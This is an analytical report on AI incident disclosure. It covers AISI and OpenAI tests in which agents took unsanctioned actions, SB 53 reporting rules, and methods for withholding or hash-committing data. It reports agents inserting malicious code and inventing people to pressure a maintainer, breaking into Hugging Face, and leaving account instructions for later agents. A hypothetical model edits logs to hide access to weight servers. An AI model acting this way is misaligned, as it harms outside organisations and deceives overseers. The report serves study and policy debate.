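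On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It later found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

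Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, across a total of 122 runs. Those figures alone don't show which model was more likely to misbehave, because that depends on how many runs each model had. The first two rows below are invented, and the third shows the real numbers.

| Mythos 5 runs | Sol runs | Actions per Mythos 5 run | Actions per Sol run | Which looks worse |
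|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Neither |
| 110 | 7 | 0.15 | 0.29 | Sol |
| 43 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.06 | Mythos 5 |

All three rows are consistent with 17 actions, two actions and 122 runs. AISI's page gives the real run counts further down than the action counts. The raw action counts make Mythos 5 look only slightly worse than the per-run rates do, with a ratio of 8.5 to 1 by count and about 7 to 1 per run.

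Counting actions is a poor way to compare the models, though, because one agent can take many. AISI says the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Counting the runs in which anything went wrong is fairer. Sol's two actions came from one such run, and the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. The rates are 9 in 43 (21 percent) for Mythos 5 and 1 in 35 (3 percent) for Sol. If the two models were equally likely to overstep and every run were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50.

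But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what earlier agents had left, the comparison would be five runs against one, and chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in five.

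The instructions also differed between runs. In some, a mistake led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. If Mythos 5 got more of these faulty instructions than Sol, AISI's mistake explains part of the gap. It doesn't explain every case, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The figures are therefore some evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to this behavior than Sol in this test, but they can't be used to measure the difference.

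The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, and their makers might advertise that. But each model had only about nine runs, and a model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would take none in nine runs about one time in eight.

### Who used the reports

Journalists used reports on the break-ins to hold OpenAI to account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used OpenAI's own technical report to show that the company had missed several warnings. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. The coverage was bad for OpenAI, but nobody misused the data. The June 27 alert is evidence of how the company responds to danger, and the public has good reason to want that evidence.

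In September, US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating several AI developers. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the reports on the attack can't have prompted it, but commission staff may use them to decide which internal records to demand.

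METR used the attack to argue for regular investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. It wants outside experts to have access to run the models involved and examine their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. The 44 incidents support METR's claim that the problem goes beyond one company, but without exposure data they can't show which company's problem is worst.

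People who want AI development to slow down can also cite the attack. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a "major warning shot" and perhaps the last. The reports are strong evidence that OpenAI's containment failed and that agents will do things they recognize as off-limits. They are weaker evidence about the models people can buy, because Wijk and colleagues think OpenAI's usual cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But those filters can't protect outsiders when the developer turns them off for a test. AISI similarly says that capable agents may cause harm inside a laboratory without anyone deliberately misusing them.

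Several incidents became public in quick succession and were easy to confuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and another testing organization disclosed new cases on August 4. Dubach notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving AISI and the testing firm Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Without that correction, a critic could have counted one incident twice or blamed OpenAI's July test for something that happened elsewhere.

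OpenAI also said that Astra, its next model, was not involved. According to its technical report, however, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. That model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. A competitor could therefore truthfully say that a close relative of Astra broke into OpenAI's systems, even though Astra took no part. As with the two versions of GPT-4o, different post-training can lead to different behavior, so the incident is a reason to test Astra but does not show how Astra would behave.

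### Whether attackers or competitors gained

Hugging Face's timeline would be the most useful of these reports to an attacker. Willison (2026) wrote that it doubles as "a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches". By then Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in, so a reader couldn't simply repeat the attack on it. OpenAI had reported the flaws in the JFrog software on its own side to JFrog, which listed eight of them in the release notes for a new version.

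JFrog's other customers were safe only after they installed the new version. Until then, attackers could use a published list of flaws to target them, the same risk as with CAISI's DeepSeek results. But JFrog had to publish something, or its customers wouldn't have known to update.

Updates can't remove the more general lesson that hundreds of agents can divide up an attack and share what they find. OpenAI's report warns that criminals and hostile states may copy this approach. The lesson is an idea hazard, but keeping it secret in August would have achieved little, because Hugging Face had already described a swarm of agents in its first post on July 16.

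Defenders are easier to find among the timeline's readers. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to rules in its products that would detect it. This helped Elastic market its products and gave its customers a checklist, which is probably the clearest documented benefit any company got from the timeline.

The Chinese developer Z.ai may have gained some publicity from Hugging Face's response to the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It used Z.ai's downloadable GLM-5.2 instead, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before they need it. An attacker could follow the same advice, but would gain little from it because AISI had already published GLM-5.2's results on hacking tasks in July. Hugging Face didn't name the models that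 refused, so competitors couldn't use its experience against a particular company. It also said it wasn't arguing against safeguards.

There is no good evidence that an attacker has used any of these reports, or that a competitor has won business from OpenAI or Anthropic because of them. The lack of evidence about attackers is weak reassurance, because they have no reason to say what they read. A rise in attacks on unpatched JFrog software soon after July 27 would be more informative. Competitors have had an obvious comparison to quote, 17 actions against two, but the developers have their own incidents to explain and may be reluctant to start that argument.

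### What delay costs

Hugging Face published a report within days of the attack instead of waiting until late August for a complete account. It didn't yet know whose agents were responsible or whether they had reached customer data, so it got some things wrong, but its users could replace their tokens at once. When OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials on July 20, the two companies could share findings and connect their investigations the same day.

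OpenAI was much slower to report a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June. OpenAI knew about it in August but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, at least ten weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

Concern about rivals can't justify delay in telling the affected organization, because a company can do that privately, without publishing anything an attacker or competitor could read. In August, AISI told GitHub, the platform its agents had misused, before it published. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted, and still published a week after discovering the problem. Publishing technical details can wait until a flaw has a fix, but the organization that owns the system needs to know sooner because it has to change its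 passwords, preserve its logs and find out whose records the intruder could see.

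## California's law: incident reports that regulators see and the public does not

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California law already required AI developers to report some safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't request copies of these reports. The law didn't cover the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, so people know about it because the two companies chose to disclose it.

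### Which developers and incidents the law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined under the law for failing to. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

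Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

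A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If an AI agent caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack and hurt nobody, its developer would probably not have to report the attack unless the agent had also deceived the developer.

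The law covers slightly more than KQED's description suggests. KQED says it covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Under the law's text, deception can be reportable even if it harms no one, and the exclusion applies only to tests designed to bring out that deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, not just that they had broken into another company's servers.

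The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security. The quoted proposal doesn't specify whether developers should have to report what they find.

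### What a report contains and who reads it

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer can amend its report later, which is useful because early accounts are often wrong, as Hugging Face's was. If a developer's AI breaks into another organization's systems, the law doesn't require the developer to tell that organization, which OpenAI delayed doing in the Medicare case.

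The state's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office can ask for more, but the law doesn't require it to ask for the model's name, its version or how much people had used it. A developer could therefore meet the minimum without telling the state which version was involved, and officials couldn't calculate an incident rate from its report.

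The office must review every report from a developer. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may get copies without the details that companies call trade secrets.

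California's constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access to official records. They justified exempting these reports from the state's public-records law by saying that the contents "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident", and did not mention competitors. Because the exemption covers every report in full, an AI developer doesn't have to show any harm, whereas Tesla's claim of competitive harm had to hold up in court.

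The exemption also has no end date, so unless legislators change the law, a report from 2026 will still be exempt in 2036. Publishing a report could easily compromise the response to an incident in the first few days, but hardly at all once the developer has fixed the fault. The exemption covers only requests made under state law. If California sent a report to a federal agency, someone could presumably request that copy under federal law, and the agency would need a federal exemption to withhold it.

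### What developers must publish

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Whenever a frontier developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report gives the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

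These documents can be hard to compare. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. Each large developer also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o more persuasive might not get a new report.

Under SB 53, the public can therefore read test results for each major version, but the records of what later went wrong stay with the state and might not identify the version.

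Outsiders have already used the public documents to accuse a developer. Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally binding. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, so critics could compare its conduct with what it had promised for models at that level. Whether or not the accusation was right, critics needed the version, the rating and the commitments to make it so precisely.

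Developers can redact the documents they publish, but only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They do not need approval before redacting, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Most AI versions stay in use for much less time than that, so an investigator who suspected that a company had hidden an embarrassing result could still demand the full text.

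### Whether the annual summary could reveal a version

Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters expects that the public won't learn which models were involved.

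Readers might still work out which developers reported some of the incidents. If the summary listed one death from loss of control, and newspapers had covered one such death and named the model, anyone could connect the report to its developer. Competitors could work out more than the public because they know about their own incidents. If the law covered only three developers, and the summary said that two had each reported a model deceiving its staff, the developer that hadn't would know that both of its competitors had. The deduction gets weaker with more developers, but anonymizing the figures still hides more from the public than from rivals. Neither group could usually identify the version unless the summary gave a date or detail that pointed to a particular release.

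### One incident, step by step

Suppose a large developer, Company X, uses version 3.1 of its model to maintain its own software. On March 2, 2026, an engineer finds that the model has been editing its activity logs to hide that it gave itself access to the servers where X stores its model weights. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and no one was hurt.

| Step | What Company X knows | What the state knows | What a competitor knows | What the public knows |
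|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2: the engineer finds the edited logs | The version, what it did and how much X had used it | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| By March 17: X reports the incident | The same | The date, a short description and that the use was internal; the version only if X includes it | Nothing | Nothing |
| April: the office sends the report to the governor | Possibly not that the governor has it | The same, but more officials know | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
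| May: a journalist requests the report | Possibly nothing about the request | That someone is looking for it | Nothing | That such reports are exempt |
| June: X releases version 3.2 to customers | What it changed after the incident | X's March report and its published documents | X's summary of its risk assessments for 3.2 | The same summary |
| 2027: the office produces its summary | Which entry is probably its own | Every incident the office has reviewed | That another developer had such an incident | That some developer had such an incident |

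After March 2, Company X must decide for itself whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that it did not, because the model never copied the weights. If X decides not to report, nobody outside the company will learn of the incident unless an employee speaks up. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling such risks who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger or a violation of the law.

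In June, X doesn't have to mention the incident. Version 3.1 never left the company, so X never had to publish a transparency report on it either. Saying nothing would probably be legal, but X can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so claiming that its models had never evaded monitoring would be illegal.

A spy could learn from the March report that X's servers had a weakness, which is a good reason to keep the report secret until X has fixed the weakness. After that, the report would be more useful to other developers than to spies, because developers could check their own models for the same trick, but the law has no procedure for warning them.

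### New York, the EU and aviation

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. CalMatters reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and said it was based on California's law, and that legislators planned to rewrite most of it to match California's. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also explain how the model was involved and identify the root cause, so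 European officials should learn much more than California's form requires. These officials must also protect trade secrets, so the public doesn't automatically see the reports.

US aviation has a different system for close calls and mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report them voluntarily to NASA, which, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has no power to punish them. The FAA agrees not to use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA removes the names of people and airlines and publishes many of the accounts in a searchable database.

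NASA's database usually keeps the type of aircraft. Many airlines fly the same type, so researchers can see what went wrong on it without learning whose aircraft it was. California's reports couldn't name the AI version without also identifying the company, because each version has one developer. NASA also receives tens of thousands of reports a year, and a report is much harder to disguise when there are only a handful. But an anonymous account of how a model hid its activity could still warn other developers, even if it left out the version.

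### What the public loses

KQED concluded that, even with the law in place, nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, but others may have had failures too. A rival that cites only public incidents will therefore make the companies that disclose the most look more dangerous than the rest.

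SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public even though it drew heavily on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which called transparency key to public trust, according to CalMatters. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead authors, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies his group had studied regularly reported incidents. He expected the law to bring much-needed disclosure, but thought its effect would depend on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

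Defenders of the law can reply that reporting incidents only to regulators with the power to act is better than reporting them to nobody. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for future policy at a time when acting too early or too late carries risks. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid in their "short and plain" statements.

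This is a good reason to keep full reports confidential for a while, but a weaker reason to keep everything secret indefinitely, because NASA gets candid reports and still publishes them. The argument also depends on the reports reaching the state, and according to Ziosi's report, California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

### Whether officials could leak or misuse reports

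Developers have reason to worry that officials who read the reports could use them for political ends. Those officials include legislators and the governor, Gavin Newsom, whom Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a likely presidential contender in 2028. An official could quote an unflattering detail about one company while the rest of the report stayed secret, and the company couldn't easily correct the impression without publishing the report. The law requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before they pass a report on, but it doesn't mention political misuse.

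Staff who read incident reports for the state could also later take what they know to a competitor of the company that filed them. *Trust but Verify* has thirteen authors, one of whom now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. There is nothing improper in that, but it shows how small the field is.

The law requires the office to protect reports on internal use from unauthorized access and to let only staff with a specific need to know see them. These protections wouldn't clearly cover reports of incidents involving customers. Asking for less information would also limit the damage from a leak, but it would make the reports less useful, and California's form already asks for very little. KQED and CalMatters both describe the law's gaps, and neither reports a leak.

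A developer might worry more about being sued. The attorney general can receive incident reports and is the only official who can sue for the law's fines. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack in July, so he didn't need a confidential report to learn about it. Even so, a cautious lawyer may now advise developers to write as little as possible.

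Legislators could copy the FAA's aviation policy and promise not to use incident reports against the companies that file them. But the FAA's promise mainly protects individuals who make honest mistakes. A large company given the same promise could escape a fine for carelessness by reporting the incident it caused.

### What the state has said about 2026

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page where developers and the public can submit reports, doesn't give the number received. State officials have given other figures. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Neither figure counts reports under SB 53, and many of these incidents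 may not have met the law's reporting threshold. If the first annual summary lists only two or three incidents, a developer could present that as proof that AI is safe, even though the low number might only reflect how few incidents the law covers.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", Jefferson Public Radio reports. He released the recommendations on November 18. They would extend reporting to more incidents and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Independent organizations would test models and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state might assign these testers itself, because testers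 who depend on developers for work have a reason to stay on good terms with them. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to maintain good relations with developers.

The recommendations need legislation, and legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. If they became law, the state would learn about more incidents, and sooner, but none of the recommendations CalMatters lists would let the public read the reports.

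## How researchers decide what to withhold

A publisher can release some fields of a dataset and withhold others, or give different fields to different people. Researchers have proposed guiding questions, review boards and technical methods for making these decisions. They designed most of these for research papers and AI models, so most need some adjustment for version–outcome data.

### Questions to ask about each field

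The decision comes down to five questions:

- Who would use this field to do harm, and do they have the skill and money?
- What would they learn that they didn't already know or couldn't easily find out?
- How much harm could they do with it, and how likely is that?
- Who would benefit from publication, and would they benefit as much from less detail?
- Could the publisher undo the release?

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, universities and other groups, has drafted a longer list of questions for researchers, including whether the people who might misuse a result have the computing power, money and expertise to do so, and how soon another group would find the same thing anyway. The nonprofit also asks researchers to imagine that a year has passed and they regret publishing, and then that they regret not publishing.

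*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, suggests that a laboratory estimate a rival's gain by imagining that another group had released the same work. The laboratory then asks whether that release would help it build powerful AI more easily or make it feel pressure to hurry. Tesla could similarly ask whether its own engineers would want to see a competitor's crashes sorted by software version.

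The decision to publish or withhold can differ for each part of a record. Suppose a record gives a model's version, how often attackers hijacked it in a test, and the text of a successful attack. An attacker could copy the text and use the rate to pick a target, but would learn almost nothing from the version number alone. A customer trying to avoid a weak version needs the version and the rate, but almost never the text. A single decision about the whole record would either give attackers the text or keep the rate from customers.

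Whether the publisher can undo the release matters most when the other answers are uncertain. Wasil and colleagues point out that someone who withholds information can release it later but can't take it back once it is published, and that trying to hide it afterward may make things worse. This is a good reason to wait before publishing a dangerous method, but a weaker reason to withhold version–outcome data, which lose value with age. If a company keeps a version's failure rate secret until it retires the version, its customers have already taken the risk, and publishing the rate can't undo that.

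### Review before publication

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations. Researchers should report what their work adds, its possible consequences and the computing power it took, and should make a habit of discussing those consequences. Heads of research groups should review risks early and commend people who identify them. Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate review to decide what to do about risky papers.

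The review is separate because judging a paper's risks takes different expertise from judging its scientific quality. The panel would include experts from several fields and could suggest redacting part of a paper, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The panel shouldn't rely only on the risks the authors list, because authors who feared rejection would list fewer. A company that collects incident data could have the same problem with its engineers. If engineers recorded every incident in full and other people decided what to publish, the engineers would have less reason to leave things out.

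Partnership on AI also advises authors to focus on what their own work makes possible. Someone who slightly improves face recognition can cite existing work on surveillance instead of repeating it. Similarly, researchers comparing two AI versions would consider what a rival could learn from the difference between them, since the general danger is usually well known.

Information reported to help reviewers can help an attacker too. Reviewers can use the reported computing power to estimate who could afford to repeat the work, and an attacker could use it to plan a budget. Readers could get ideas for misuse from a published discussion of the risks, so Partnership on AI suggests that journals could require the discussion for review but redact parts of it before publication. It also warns that people who complete a review may wrongly believe they have found every risk.

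Wasil and colleagues propose a review board inside each laboratory, with at least one member from each of the technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read a paper's abstract and decide whether it needed a full review. If it did, they would have a fixed period, such as two weeks, to recommend publishing it, withholding it or publishing it with some details removed. At the rate laboratories were then publishing, the researchers expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review.

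These board members would work for the company whose results they reviewed. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that someone who opposed a popular release might fear retaliation, and the same fear could stop a member from recommending that the company publish an embarrassing failure. Under the proposal, each laboratory would also decide whether the board's decisions are binding, and the board would consider corporate interests as well as catastrophic risks. A board could therefore withhold a failure rate to protect sales without breaking the proposal's rules.

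Before a major release, staff would also complete a form with ten questions. For one, they would suppose that the release had caused a catastrophe and explain what might have happened. The suggested threshold for a catastrophe is 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Few tables of incidents could plausibly cause that much harm, so a company would need a lower threshold for version–outcome data. Staff would finish by proposing what to release, to whom, when, how and why. This part of the form is the best suited to deciding field by field what to publish.

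Checklists have reduced fatal complications in health care, but many of those checklists consist of clear steps, such as counting surgical instruments. Nobody can check off the effects of a publication that way. Wasil and colleagues worry that staff would treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they had already made.

Biologists have more experience with outside boards. In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended removing important methods from a paper on making a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers paused such work for about a year, and *Science* eventually published the paper. The board had reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unclear, as Partnership on AI notes, whether anyone would have followed the original advice. The board can't enforce its recommendations,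 and some scientists have said they would have published a paper even if the board had objected.

### When one group can publish, or block, for everyone

A board can decide only for its own organization. If several groups hold the same information, the least cautious of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful releases too likely even if every group means well.

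Suppose that publishing something would do more harm than good, and that each of N groups has an independent chance p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of five groups has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41 percent. With ten groups, it is 65 percent.

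The risk in this example is high because the most optimistic group decides for all five, even though no group is selfish or biased. The result depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same expert, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release falls toward 10 percent.

The groups could share their data and discuss the decision, but if the data are hazardous, sharing them may itself cause the harm. A group can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if all the others have held back, so it should ask what they might have noticed that it missed. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias toward publishing. It recommends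 deferring to existing laws and customs instead, and gives the example of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information prone to misuse.

The opposite failure occurs when any one group can block a release. Suppose publication would do more good than harm, but all five groups must agree to it and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that useful data stay secret is again 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this rule to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. With AI incidents, the company whose product failed often has the veto. It has reasons to object even when it doesn't think the data are dangerous, so the real chance of secrecy may be much higher.

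If the five groups voted and accepted the majority's decision, that decision would be wrong only if at least three of them made the same mistake. The chance of that is about 0.9 percent, whether the mistake is to publish or to withhold. A vote works only if everyone who holds the data takes part and respects the result, and a group determined to publish has little reason to join.

Whether too much or too little is likely to be published depends on who has the data. Anyone can test a downloadable model, so many groups could discover the same weakness, and any one of them could publish it. But often only the company, and perhaps a regulator, has a model's deployment records, so the greater danger with those is that a single holder will block publication of useful data.

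Acting alone can also be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, objects that they concede the historical record does not support their case against unilateral action. An employee who reveals a dangerous version when everyone else at the company wants to keep it secret is acting unilaterally, and the public may well benefit.

### Releasing part of the data

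A delay gives a developer time to fix a flaw before others learn of it. Partnership on AI distinguishes between waiting until safeguards are in place and announcing a release date in advance. An announced date is safer for incident data, because a company that waits for safeguards can keep postponing publication by finding something else to fix. But delay does little to protect people who run a downloaded model and never replace it, and results published after a version has gone out of use come too late to help customers.

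Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers delay publishing a sensitive finding until another team publishes something sufficiently similar. The researchers would write up the finding, record the date, and store it in an encrypted private repository with a statement of why they withheld it. If no one published a similar finding within a set time, they could choose to publish theirs. The record would help them claim credit for the discovery, though they would probably have to share the citations and press coverage. Somebody would also have to judge what counted as similar.

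This arrangement works better for discoveries such as algorithms, which another team can make independently, than for incident records. Other teams can't independently find out how often a company's model failed its customers, so the records would be released only if the company chose to publish them.

Grouping versions protects information about how much each update changed, but it can hide a bad update. If four versions each have 20 incidents per million uses, and a fifth with the same number of uses has 120, the group's rate is 40. Customers using the fifth version would not know that their risk was three times the published average.

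Removing written accounts of incidents keeps attackers from copying the details, but readers may then blame the software for a person's mistake. A publisher can replace each account with a category, such as "software fault" or "operator error". That works only if whoever assigns the categories is careful and honest, since a company could put its most embarrassing incidents under "other".

A publisher can also give sensitive fields only to people who need them. In 2012, according to Wasil and colleagues, scientists who had discovered a new form of a highly lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with colleagues so they could develop an antitoxin quickly. Computer security teams label information by how far a recipient may share it: with nobody else (red), with people who need it (amber), with closely trusted people (green) or with anyone (white).

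Vetting is harder when the publisher doesn't already know who could help. Partnership on AI notes that anyone can claim to be researching defenses, that checking such claims takes resources, and that turning people away can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. A company that does its own vetting can exclude its critics. It can require recipients to sign an agreement not to share the data, but someone who intends to misuse the data may break the agreement. Having more recipients also makes a leak more likely, which is why Conjecture shares its secrets with only a few people.

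An independent auditor with a small team could examine everything and publish only the conclusions. Readers would have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. An auditor who checks only the company's records would miss incidents that nobody recorded.

### Proving later what was known

A company that withholds a record can still publish its cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file. The program always calculates the same hash from the same file. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash. When the company later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one.

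Robert Hooke used a similar method in the 17th century to claim his law of springs before explaining it. He published the scrambled letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, which spell *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Wasil and colleagues unscramble them as "Ut Pondus sic Tensio", but the anagram has no *p* or *d*. Readers can reject the wrong solution by counting letters, much as they can reject an altered file by calculating its hash.

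Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described security flaws that the model had found in other organizations' software during testing. More than 99 percent had not been patched, so the researchers described several without naming the software or giving precise details. They conceded that this made "some of our claims difficult to verify", and published hashes of various reports they were withholding. They promised to replace each hash with the report itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

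Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of such hashes, which had 7,349 entries on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger is a working example of releasing data field by field, though it covers flaws found by several Claude models and so doesn't record what one version can do. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, it publishes only the hash and a date. After reporting it, Anthropic adds the status, the date of discovery and the estimated severity. It names the software and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

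A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true. The evidence that these flaws are real comes mainly from outside security firms, which had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2 percent. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2, it had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without that review.

The ledger's dates are also weaker evidence than its hashes. Anthropic takes them from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it calculated a hash or first listed it. Someone who saved a copy of the page can prove that a hash existed by the day they saved it, but has to trust Anthropic about any earlier date. A company could avoid this by having somebody else record the date. Partnership on AI suggests sending the work to a trusted party, such as a journal.

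A company could cheat by hashing two contradictory records and later revealing only the flattering one. A permanent public list of hashes discourages this, because readers can see that the company never revealed the other record. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries in its ledger and marks them as withdrawn.

Short records need extra protection. If a company published the hash of an incident count of 31, a competitor could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and find the match almost instantly. The company should add a long random string to the record before hashing it, and reveal the string when it releases the record.

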